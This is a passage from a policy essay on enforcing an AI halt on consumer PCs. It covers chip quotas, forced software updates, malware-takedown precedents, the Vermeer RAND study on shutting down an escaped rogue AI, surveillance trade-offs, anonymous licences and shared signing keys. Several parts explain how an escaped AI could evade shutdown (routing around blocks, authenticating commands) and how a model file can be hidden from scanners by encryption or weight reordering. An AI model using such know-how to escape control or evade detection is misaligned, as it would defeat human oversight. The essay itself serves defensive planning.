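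Some supporters of a halt would go further and close the factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors could enforce this without knowing anything about users, and Plan A would already have American and Chinese inspectors in those factories. But the same factories make processors for new phones and laptops, so a complete shutdown would gradually leave hospitals, businesses and households with ageing equipment. A moratorium on only graphics chips would avoid much of that, though manufacturers could then put more graphics and AI circuits into ordinary processors.

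The table compares how these measures would affect the world's roughly 300 million PCs suited to AI. It assumes that people normally replace a fifth of them each year and that the total would otherwise stay the same. The last column gives the share of the remaining PCs that a frontier training run would use if it needed 15 million, as it might today.

| Measure | Capable PCs after three years | Share needed for a frontier run |
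|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 million | 5% |
| Quota that halves sales | 210 million | 7% |
| All new PCs redesigned so that they cannot train | 120 million | 12.5% |
| No new PCs produced | 120 million | 12.5% |
| Buy-back of half the PCs, with no new capable ones sold to replace them | 150 million | 10% |

The figures for the production halt are optimistic, because people who could not buy a new PC would keep their old one longer. A redesign has the same effect on the number of PCs that can train but still lets people replace their computers, so it is the better choice if it is technically possible. A quota is the easiest to introduce but achieves the least within three years.

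Better algorithms would outweigh all of these differences. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a frontier run at today's level would take about 560,000 PCs after three years, less than half a percent of the 120 million that the strictest measures would leave. The number of PCs hardly matters for misuse by one person, because even a buy-back combined with a production halt would leave tens of millions of machines that can run a small model.

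## Stopping workloads through software, servers and networks

Chip licences, design limits and quotas mostly affect devices that people haven't bought yet. Governments could reach many of the devices already in homes, because most regularly accept software from a company over the internet. During a halt, governments could use those connections to delete a dangerous model or block the programs that run it. They could also close the servers that coordinate pooled devices, or cut the traffic between those devices. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of software controls on AI computing as Low, and warn that they may be easier to subvert than other methods.

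### Updates, drivers and app stores

An operating system controls which programs can start and how they use the hardware, so an update to it can change almost anything about a device. The maker signs each update, and the device checks the signature before installing it. During a halt, Microsoft could issue a Windows update that blocks listed models from opening. Windows installs most updates automatically, although home users can pause them for up to five weeks.

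Sony has already used an update to remove a general computing ability from a consumer device. Early PlayStation 3 consoles let their owners install Linux, a free operating system, and researchers joined the consoles into cheap computing clusters. In April 2010, Sony released an update that removed the feature, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online gaming network, which gave people who played games a strong reason to install it but didn't affect those who used the console only for computing. Some owners sued, and Sony settled.

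Graphics drivers could also stop dangerous workloads. Nvidia could release a driver that checks which model a program is loading, but owners could keep the old one. Microsoft could prevent this by adding old drivers to its blocklist, which already stops Windows from loading drivers with known security flaws. A PC with a blocked driver would fall back to a basic display mode until its owner installed the new version. Games and video editing would stop working properly on any PC that could not install it, probably including many with cards that Nvidia no longer supports. The new driver would also have to resist tampering better than Nvidia's mining limiter did.

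Removing an app from a store usually stops only new downloads. When Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025, people who had already installed the app kept it. Google can also delete apps from phones remotely, as it did in 2011 after dozens of malicious ones appeared in its store.

Windows and macOS both include tools that look for and delete known malicious files. Microsoft and Apple often update the lists of these files, and most users never notice. In July 2019, Apple used its tool to delete a hidden web server that the video-calling program Zoom had left on Macs. Websites could use the server to switch on people's cameras. Zoom was a legitimate company, and Apple did not ask users to approve the deletion.

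A tool like this could easily recognise an unaltered copy of a dangerous model by its fingerprint, but every quantized or fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint. A better tool would compare a sample of the weights with those of the original, since quantizing and fine-tuning usually leave most weights close to their old values. Someone could still hide the model by encrypting the file, or by reordering the nodes within each layer, which moves the weights without affecting the output. Checking the model in memory, after the computer has decrypted it, would get around encryption, but a simple comparison would still miss the reordered version.

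| Channel | Who operates it | Effect on a device | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system update | Microsoft, Apple, Google, phone and console makers | Blocks listed models or the programs that run them | Offline devices, devices too old for updates, most Linux PCs |
| Driver revocation | Microsoft, working with the makers of graphics chips | Stops an old driver from loading | Offline PCs, Linux PCs, PCs whose owners turn the check off |
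| App-store removal | Apple, Google, console makers | Stops new installations and sometimes deletes existing ones | Programs that people install from elsewhere, as most PC users do |
| Built-in malware removal | Microsoft, Apple, Google | Deletes listed files | Offline devices, Linux PCs, disguised files |

Each company can use its own channel whenever it likes, but a government has to persuade or compel the company. It is unclear whether American courts can make a company write new software for this purpose. In 2016, Apple contested an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Most of these companies are American, so the US government would have far more influence over the world's devices than any other government. Governments that distrusted it could move their citizens to other systems, and the Chinese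 company Huawei already makes one.

Linux is the largest gap on PCs. Anyone can change its code, so an owner could remove a check or choose a version whose developers never added one. Nvidia has published part of its Linux driver as open source since 2022, and volunteers maintain an independent driver for its cards. Only a few percent of desktop PCs run Linux, but the share is probably much higher among people who run large models at home, and anyone else can install it for free in about an hour. Someone who expected a halt could also keep an old copy of Windows and an old driver on a PC that never goes online.

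### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident on 19 July 2024 showed how quickly a company can disable computers around the world. CrowdStrike sells security software to businesses, and part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. That day, the company sent out a configuration file to help the software recognise a type of attack. The file made the software look for a twenty-first input when it had only twenty, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows, in many cases again after every restart.

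CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. CrowdStrike could not send a correction to computers that would not start, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on many of them. By the company's count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online after ten days.

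A halt aimed at the 300 million PCs suited to AI would involve about 35 times as many machines as the CrowdStrike outage. If a faulty update disabled 1% of them, 3 million PCs would not start, most of them in homes without a technician. The usual precaution is to send an update to a small group first and watch for problems. CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to all its customers at once, and promised afterwards to release such files in stages. But a government facing an emergency would be tempted to skip the stages, because they take longer and other owners could learn of the halt from the first stage and disconnect.

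### Removing malware from private computers

Police have also deleted software from private computers, usually without telling the owners first. Emotet was malicious software that spread by email and then installed other criminals' programs. The computers it infected formed a *botnet*, a network of machines that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, police from several countries jointly took over Emotet's servers. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators identified the internet addresses of about 1.6 million apparently infected computers, over 45,000 of them in the United States.

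The infected computers regularly downloaded updates from those servers. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, and the computers downloaded it as an ordinary update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised addresses on their networks, and Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether the criminals had their email address.

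On 25 April, police went further and uninstalled Emotet. SecurityWeek (2021) reports that the Dutch police cleaned roughly one million computers, while HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) credits the German police. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes how Emotet reappeared in November, almost ten months after the takedown, because another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived its own takedown, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted over 140,000 TrickBot victims since then.

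The PlugX case is closer to an AI system that copies itself, because the malware kept spreading after its makers had abandoned it. Hackers backed by the Chinese government released this version in 2020. It copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from there to other computers. In September 2023, researchers at the French company Sekoia found that the address of its control server was available and took it over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that about 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server within six months. The number of infected computers could be quite different, because several computers can share one address and a computer's address can change (SecurityWeek, *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*).

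PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The same reply from the server could trigger it on every infected computer, but copies on USB drives survived. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a program that cleaned infected drives, but only those plugged in at the time. It was more intrusive because it moved and deleted files on people's drives. Neither method worked on computers that never went online, which the researchers, quoted by Security Affairs, called "beyond our reach".

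Sekoia let each country decide whether to delete the malware within its borders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections, 22 expressed interest in removal, and ten carried it out. Their campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses. That is about as many messages as the worm caused new infections in three days, based on Sekoia's earlier estimate of 20,000 a day.

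The FBI ran the American operation with French police, under nine court warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. It first tested PlugX's self-delete command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send investigators any of the owner's content. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its address. If the computer was in the United States, the server sent PlugX a command to delete its files, remove the settings that started it automatically, stop running and delete itself.

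The Justice Department says this removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI had seen at least 45,000 American IP addresses contact the server since September 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. These figures don't give a success rate, because the larger one counts addresses, which may have changed many times. The FBI asked the court to let it delay telling owners until 11 January 2025, so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and alter the malware. It then relied mainly on internet providers to tell their customers, along with public announcements.

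Both operations worked because the malware accepted commands from a server that the police had taken over. A model file doesn't receive commands from a server, and its owner can run it offline. Copies of an escaped AI system might well send each other messages, but a capable system would probably verify who had sent a command. PlugX didn't verify this, and its encryption was weak. Resistance doesn't always succeed, however. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes the disruption of a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, despite its operators' attempts to prevent the disruption.

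It also matters whether the computer's owner wants the program removed. People generally want malware off their computers, and would feel the same about an escaped AI system or a program that had hijacked their PC for a training run. But someone who downloaded a dangerous model on purpose could restore it from a backup within minutes.

### Closing servers and blocking traffic

Devices that work together need a network, so a government can stop them without changing the devices. The simplest way is to close the service that coordinates them. The Pluralis-8B network, for example, lost about 15 machines a day, so without replacements it would have started to run short within weeks.

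A project can prepare for the loss of a server by keeping spare servers in other countries, or by doing without a central server. When an American court order led Napster, a music-sharing service, to shut down in 2001, people moved to systems such as BitTorrent, in which computers can find one another directly. But investigators can join an open network too and see the addresses of the machines that exchange data with theirs, as copyright owners do on BitTorrent. Participants can hide their addresses by using relay services, though this slows the exchange somewhat.

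Internet providers could also look for training traffic and block it. Encryption hides the contents, but the provider still sees how much data a customer sends, when, and where it goes. With the strongest compression described earlier, each machine training a 10-billion-parameter model would send about 275 MB per exchange. If exchanges happened every 45 minutes, as in the INTELLECT-1 run, that would average 0.8 megabits per second, less than a typical video call. Slowing every home's uploads to 5 megabits per second would do little to hinder training, because each exchange would still take only about seven minutes.

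Internet providers can disrupt gaming cards more easily when the cards split a model's layers between homes, because they then exchange data constantly. If providers added 200 milliseconds to every transfer in the earlier example of sixteen homes running a trillion-parameter model, each token would take at least 4 seconds instead of 0.8, and a 20,000-token answer would take over 22 hours. The same delay would spoil video calls and online games for everyone else, unless providers could apply it only to suspected participants. Devices that each run a whole small model exchange only short pieces of text, which look much like other encrypted web traffic.

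Network controls cannot stop a model running on an isolated machine, because all the computation happens on that machine. A government could still limit what the user does with the output. A cyberattack usually has to reach its target over a network, so a provider can disconnect an attacker it has traced, although attackers often work through other people's computers. Disconnecting someone would not stop them from following instructions for a biological weapon.

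### Shutting down the internet

A government can cut off most of a country's internet access if it controls the main providers. Egypt's government did this for five days during the protests of January 2011, at a direct cost the OECD estimated at about $90 million. Some Egyptians still got online by calling foreign providers on dial-up modems. A similar shutdown would interrupt pooled training, but the machines could save their weights and resume afterwards, so a five-month run would finish about five days late.

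In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the internet worldwide. He assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looks only at measures that could have global reach and that the United States could, at least in theory, take alone and at short notice.

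One approach is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange announcements of the addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control most of those providers at the same time, many of which are abroad, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI system might also set up routes through smaller networks.

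Another approach targets the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical option. Most lookups would keep working for about a day, however, because other servers keep copies of the records. An AI system could also avoid the lookups by using numerical addresses directly.

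Governments could also physically disconnect the internet. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and over 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

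Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI system. People would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to coordinate or to download updates and malware removal tools that could help. Providers could try to block everything except a list of approved servers, including those that deliver updates, but they would have to prepare and test the list beforehand. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. Vermeer expects massive economic harm unless governments make these services more resilient first.

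Vermeer's most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and a windowless, metal-clad building reduces it about tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

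Governments might instead release specialised AI programs that spread from computer to computer. Some would use up the computing power the escaped system needs, and others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer rates these programs as relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to defeat the escaped system, and a less restricted one might itself escape.

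Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective, so prevention is essential. The study does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and assumes that governments have not prepared together. The conclusion about existing tools therefore applies less to a coordinated response that governments planned in advance, which Vermeer recommends.

Barnett and colleagues suggest preparations that would slow an AI system's spread. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms could verify that their customers are real people, and developers could find and fix software flaws before an AI system exploits them. Governments would also need a way to find the computers the system runs on. Investigators might trace it through its internet addresses, but Barnett and colleagues warn that this could prove effectively impossible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*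 exercises, participants acted as senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. They identified establishing who or what was responsible as one of their main needs.

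## How much each method needs to know about users

To find the computers that run a dangerous model, a government has to learn something about their owners. Opponents of a halt often say that extending it to consumer hardware would require total surveillance. Whether they are right depends on how governments enforce the halt and on what counts as total surveillance.

Forms of surveillance differ in what information an authority collects, whom it collects it from, and whether it can link the information to a name. Smart electricity meters record a single number, but in every household, and the supplier knows which household each number belongs to. A wiretap records everything someone says on the phone, but police tap only a few people. Surveillance is *total* if an authority collects detailed records of what everyone does and can trace those records to individuals.

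### Bostrom's argument for total surveillance

The best-known argument that society might need total surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Bostrom attributes this to luck. His argument for surveillance has four premises:

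1. If technological development continues, somebody will eventually discover a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. The knowledge will spread, and the materials will be too common to remove from circulation.
3. A few people will want to use it, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
4. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt.

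It follows that civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless states become much better at watching people. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At that rate, the owners of the world's 300 million PCs suited to AI would include over 300 such people. The threat of prison would not deter them. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because a few people could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive technology.

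Bostrom illustrates the necessary surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would analyse the recordings live. If it detected suspicious activity, an officer would watch the recording and might send the police. The system could hide faces and names until investigators needed them, but surveillance would still be total because the authority could reveal them at any time. Encryption would offer no protection, since the cameras would record what people type and what appears on their screens. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

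He does not recommend building the system. He regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. But it would take years to build, and a new danger might emerge with only days of warning. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though this would still make oppression more likely.

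Consumer AI does not yet satisfy the first premise. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices at most a modest measurable benefit, and even a serious cyberattack from a home PC would kill far fewer than 15% of humanity. The other premises fit better, because nobody can take back published weights and gaming cards are already in people's homes.

The blog post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* disputes two of Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development will not necessarily continue. The first objection is only partly reassuring, because in Bostrom's worst cases one person is enough, although that person would also need the skill to carry out the attack. The second is more useful for designing a halt, because restrictions on research and on new open-weight models aim to stop technological development and require much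 less knowledge of what ordinary people do.

Surveillance can also target the materials an attack requires instead of computers. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy synthesis machines. An authority would then watch those companies' customers rather than everyone with a graphics card. This approach doesn't work for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs no special materials.

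### What each method reveals

Enforcement methods for consumer hardware vary widely in what they reveal, and none reveals as much as Bostrom's tags would.

| Method | What an authority learns | About whom | Tied to a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limit | Nothing after the sale | Nobody | No |
| Sales quota | How many capable chips each company sells | Manufacturers | No, unless shops have to record buyers |
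| Whole-chip licence | The chip's identity number, when it renews and from which internet address | Every owner of a licensed chip | Indirectly, through the address or a sales record |
| Workload licence | The same, and possibly which models and programs the chip runs | Every owner of a licensed chip | Indirectly, through the address or a sales record |
| Device scan | Which devices contain a listed model or behave suspiciously | Everyone whose device has the scanner | Yes, if the scanner reports matches |
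| Network block | Who exchanges data with whom, when and how much | Every customer of the internet provider | Yes, because the provider bills its customers |

A sales quota needs no information about buyers if it limits only total sales. If a government also wanted to stop one person from collecting hundreds of cards, shops would have to check identities and share their records.

Renewing a whole-chip licence can reveal the owner's routine, though not what the chip computes. If a PC renewed its licence every time it started, each renewal would leave a record of the time and the PC's internet address. Those records would show roughly when the owner gets up, goes on holiday and moves house.

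How much a workload licence reveals about users depends on where the check happens. A chip that compares each model with a stored list does not have to report the result to anyone. If the chip has to request approval for each program instead, the authority gets a list of everything the owner runs. People who fine-tune their own models would reveal the most, since every version would need approval.

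### An anonymous chip licence

Cryptography can hide much of what a whole-chip licence would otherwise reveal. In a *blind signature*, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, someone signs a message without seeing it. The usual comparison is to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the document inside.

Suppose that each licence lets a chip run for one day and that chips collect 30 at a time. The procedure for each licence would be:

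1. The chip picks a long random licence number and calculates a fingerprint of it, *h*.
2. It multiplies the fingerprint by a secret random factor, which hides it.
3. It sends the hidden fingerprint to the issuer with an attestation that it is a genuine chip. The issuer checks the attestation and makes sure that the chip has not already had its 30 licences for the month.
4. The issuer signs the hidden fingerprint with its private key and sends it back.
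5. The chip removes the random factor, which leaves a valid signature on a licence number that the issuer has never seen.
6. On the day of use, the chip sends an authorizing server the licence number, the signature and a fresh random number. The server checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the licence before. It then signs the fresh number, and the chip runs for a day.

The arithmetic uses the RSA signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. All results are remainders after division by *N*. If the chip's random factor is *r*, then:

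hidden fingerprint = *h* × *r*ᵉ

issuer's reply = (*h* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *h*ᵈ × *r*

finished signature = *h*ᵈ × *r* ÷ *r* = *h*ᵈ

Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which should give *h*. For example, suppose *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, with a fingerprint of 5 and a random factor of 2. The chip calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the chip divides that by 2 to get the signature, 14. Raising 14 to the power *e* leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the fingerprint. Real keys have hundreds of digits.

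The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the server later sees 5 and 14. The issuer cannot match the two pairs even if it also runs the server, because for every licence there is a random factor that would have turned its fingerprint into 7. Each request therefore fits every licence equally well. Apple has used a similar scheme since 2022 to let iPhones show websites that they are genuine devices without revealing which ones, so the method works on a large scale. Petrie's 2024 design would need changes to use this method, since each of its licences names a chip.

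The mathematics hides the link between a chip and its licences, but other clues could reveal it. Messages would expose the chip's internet address to the server unless they went through a relay run by someone else. A chip that used a licence seconds after collecting it would be easy to match by timing. A dishonest issuer could also sign one person's licences with a special key and recognise them later, so everyone would need a way to confirm that all chips use the same public key. Even if these safeguards worked, the issuer would still know that a particular chip exists and collects licences.

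Anonymity does not interfere with a general halt. The issuer stops signing licences, the server stops accepting them, and every chip stops within a day. Stopping one offender is harder. The authority can refuse that person's chip a new batch, but it cannot recognise the licences the chip already holds, so the chip may keep running for up to 30 days. The offender could also buy licences from someone else, because licences are not tied to particular chips. Smaller batches would shorten the delay but make it easier to match licence requests with licence use.

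The attestation in step 3 still identifies the chip. Many Intel processors include a system called EPID, which lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. A service can exclude a misbehaving chip by keeping a message the chip signed and requiring every chip to prove it did not sign that message. This works against someone who cheats an online service, since the cheating leaves a signed message, but someone who runs a dangerous model offline leaves no message that the authority could use to exclude the chip.

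Anonymous licences therefore suit a halt that applies to everyone, or to every chip of a certain type. They work poorly against individual misuse, which is the danger a single consumer device poses.

### Scanning devices for forbidden workloads

To catch individuals, a government could require every device to look for dangerous models or the activity of running them. Suppose a billion devices have a scanner, 100 of their owners are preparing serious harm, and the scanner catches all 100. If it also raises a false alarm on one innocent device in a thousand, it flags about a million innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is then:

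100 ÷ (100 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.01%

Spending an hour on each alarm would keep about 550 investigators busy for a year. That workload would shrink only if false alarms became extremely rare.

| False alarms | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 |

Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of several cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The scanner would have to be a hundred times more accurate to reach even that ratio. A second test that also wrongly flags one in a thousand could reduce the million false alarms to 1,000, but only if the tests made unrelated mistakes, and the same unusual but harmless program might well set off both.

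How often a scanner raises false alarms depends on what it looks for. A scanner that checks for the fingerprint of an exact file almost never flags a different file by accident, but one that tries to recognise suspicious activity makes many more mistakes. Even a correct match doesn't show what the user intends to do with the file. If a million people had downloaded a model before governments banned it, and 100 of them planned to misuse it, a scanner that made no errors would still flag nearly a million people who had no such plans.

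Apple came close to introducing a scanner on this scale. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe the precautions in its design:

- The phone would check only photos on their way to Apple's online storage.
- An image could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.
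- Encryption would hide all matches from Apple until an account had 30 of them.
- Apple's servers would then run a second, secret test on the matching photos, and an employee would look at low-resolution copies before anyone reported the user.

Apple's system used a kind of fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a photo. That tolerance also allows accidental matches, so Apple wanted 30 matches. Within about two weeks, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting program from an existing version of the iPhone's software. Within 48 hours of its publication, others had made harmless-looking images whose fingerprints matched those of different images, and had released a tool for making more. Apple postponed the launch, then dropped the plan in December 2022.

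Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security experts, conclude that even Apple's careful design was not trustworthy. They accept that people already run scanners such as antivirus software on their devices, but these protect the owner, whereas a government's scanner works against the owner. They also object to such scanning beyond Apple's design. Offenders can study a scanner on their own devices until they find a way past it. In one study, researchers could alter 99.9% of images almost imperceptibly so that the scanner no longer matched them. Governments could order companies to add new targets, and outsiders could not check the list because possessing the images is a crime. The scanner would also give hackers a new way into every device.

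China tried something similar in 2009, when it required every PC sold in the country to come with a program called Green Dam. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Faults in the program let any website a user visited take control of the PC.

Some of these objections apply less to AI models than to photos. A government could publish the fingerprints of banned models, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. Auditors with access to the files could confirm that each entry was a dangerous model and not, for example, one the government disliked for its answers about politics. Other objections apply more to models. A threshold of 30 matches protects people with large photo collections from chance errors, but someone planning an attack may have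 only one model.

A scanner could also block a listed model without reporting it, so nobody else would learn anything about the owner. This would prevent most of the surveillance, but offenders could keep altering a model until it ran, at no risk to themselves. Secret reporting would make such attempts risky, but it would also mean watching everyone else.

Abelson and colleagues would rather limit searches to suspects, with a court's permission. They point out that the expense of a search protects the public by forcing the police to choose their targets. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so similar surveillance of 100 suspects would cost about $12 million. But investigators would first need to know whom to suspect. They may find clues if a plot involves buying laboratory equipment, but they may find none if someone is testing a model on an offline PC.

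### The dispute over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A led to a public argument about surveillance in July 2026, although it leaves consumer devices alone at first. Several critics compared its chip rules to an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Scott Alexander replied at Astral Codex Ten that the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. He compared them with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and pharmacies to have good security, but which most people hardly notice. He guessed roughly that the AI chip industry is now more burdensome to work in than about 50% of American industries, and that the rules would raise this to about 95%, though his personal estimate was only 75%.

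The comparison with medicines works well for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies. It is less reassuring for sales to the public. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Plan A needs no such database because ordinary people don't buy data-centre chips. Regulating gaming cards in the same way would mean keeping a register of everyone who owns one.

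Other critics worry about what governments could see inside the data centres. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, one of them pointed out that Plan A would place optical taps on the cables so that inspectors could read what the computers process. If most of the economy comes to depend on AI, the taps could expose nearly everything people do. Plan A includes a promise that companies will not keep some consumers' conversations, but the critic said the full promise would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a millionth of the computing that the plan eventually allows. The critic also found no mechanism to make governments honour the promise.

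A member of the project replied that the plan would still work if the promise covered much more computing, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. But he accepted that governments could start with Plan A and later drop its protections. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that the US government can already find out what happens in American data centres, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see how companies train AI. The government may already have those powers, but a permanent tap would make them much cheaper to use, so Abelson and colleagues' point about the cost of searches applies here as well.

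Alexander also argues that monitoring is already normal. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided not to. People who dislike such monitoring can now run an open-weight model at home. Plan A would let them keep that model, but its ban on new ones would leave them with increasingly outdated AI. Consumer hardware therefore protects users from surveillance, but it could also let some AI workloads continue during a halt.

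A more fundamental objection is that AI chips cannot be regulated like other dangerous goods. Governments can control uranium without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips are general-purpose computers, and critics say no known technique stops only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy and freedom. This is not a strong argument against limits on large-scale training, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run without reading anyone's conversations. It is much stronger against controls on a single consumer device, where every known check either misses altered models or gets in the way of harmless users.

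A law that let powerful computers run only approved software would remove a choice that buyers now have. Some supporters of chip controls reply that iPhones and games consoles already work this way, and few owners feel oppressed. But people choose those devices, and anyone who wants more freedom can buy a PC.

Alexander's reply holds as long as dangerous training requires a large share of the world's devices. For that case, Plan A proposes a tax or quota on consumer chips and a redesign that prevents training, and these measures collect no information about individual users. The reply fails if a single device could cause serious harm. Alexander separates a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it, and his example of harmful enforcement is the American ban on cocaine, which led to unannounced police raids and street searches. A ban on running certain models at home would resemble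 the cocaine ban more than the inspection of medicine factories. Millions of people would already own the equipment, many would want to keep using it freely, and the police could find violations only by looking inside homes or computers.

A government could avoid mass surveillance by requiring devices to run only approved software and to report nothing. Users would lose the freedom to run their own programs, and older devices without the restriction would remain in use for years. To catch people who used those devices for dangerous workloads, the government would need either evidence against particular suspects or a way to watch everyone.

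## Who would hold the switch and under what rules

Whoever can stop dangerous workloads on private computers can also turn those computers off for other reasons, or by mistake. Smaller incidents suggest what could go wrong. In early 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to retract it. In August 2011, San Francisco's BART transit agency cut mobile phone service in some stations to disrupt a planned protest. A thief, a confused official or an abusive government could do far more damage with a switch that covered hundreds of millions of PCs.

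### Shared signing

After its false missile warning, Hawaii began to require two people to approve each alert. *Shared signing* builds a similar rule into the device. In a *k-of-n* scheme, a device obeys a message only if at least *k* of *n* bodies approve it. Each body can have its own key, and the device checks for *k* separate signatures. Alternatively, each body can hold a share of one key, and any *k* of them can produce a signature together without anyone ever having the whole key.

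Petrie recommends a quorum of this kind for AI chips, and a different set of keys for each batch. If a government divided 300 million PCs into 100 equal batches and the holders stored each batch's keys separately, someone who stole one batch's keys could affect only 3 million PCs.

Suppose that the five holders are a court, a security agency, a technical standards institute, a consumer organisation and a foreign regulator, and that any three can approve a message. One or two dishonest holders can do nothing on their own, but three can misuse the switch. The scheme also keeps working if one or two holders are unavailable, but three absences block it. In general:

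dishonest holders needed for misuse = *k*

unavailable holders needed to block = *n* − *k* + 1

If each holder has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three do is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single holder the risk would be 5%, so sharing the key cuts it about fortyfold. But this assumes the holders are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a president can dismiss the heads of three of the five bodies, the president effectively controls the switch. If all five bodies keep their keys in the same product, one flaw in it could expose every key.

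### Signatures to run or to stop

What three holders can do depends on whether devices need signatures to run, as in Petrie's designs, or need them to stop.

| Under a 3-of-5 rule | Devices need signatures to run | Devices need signatures to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three dishonest holders sign | They can keep chosen devices running through a halt | They can disable devices |
| Three holders are unavailable or refuse | Every device stops when its licence runs out | Nobody can order a halt |

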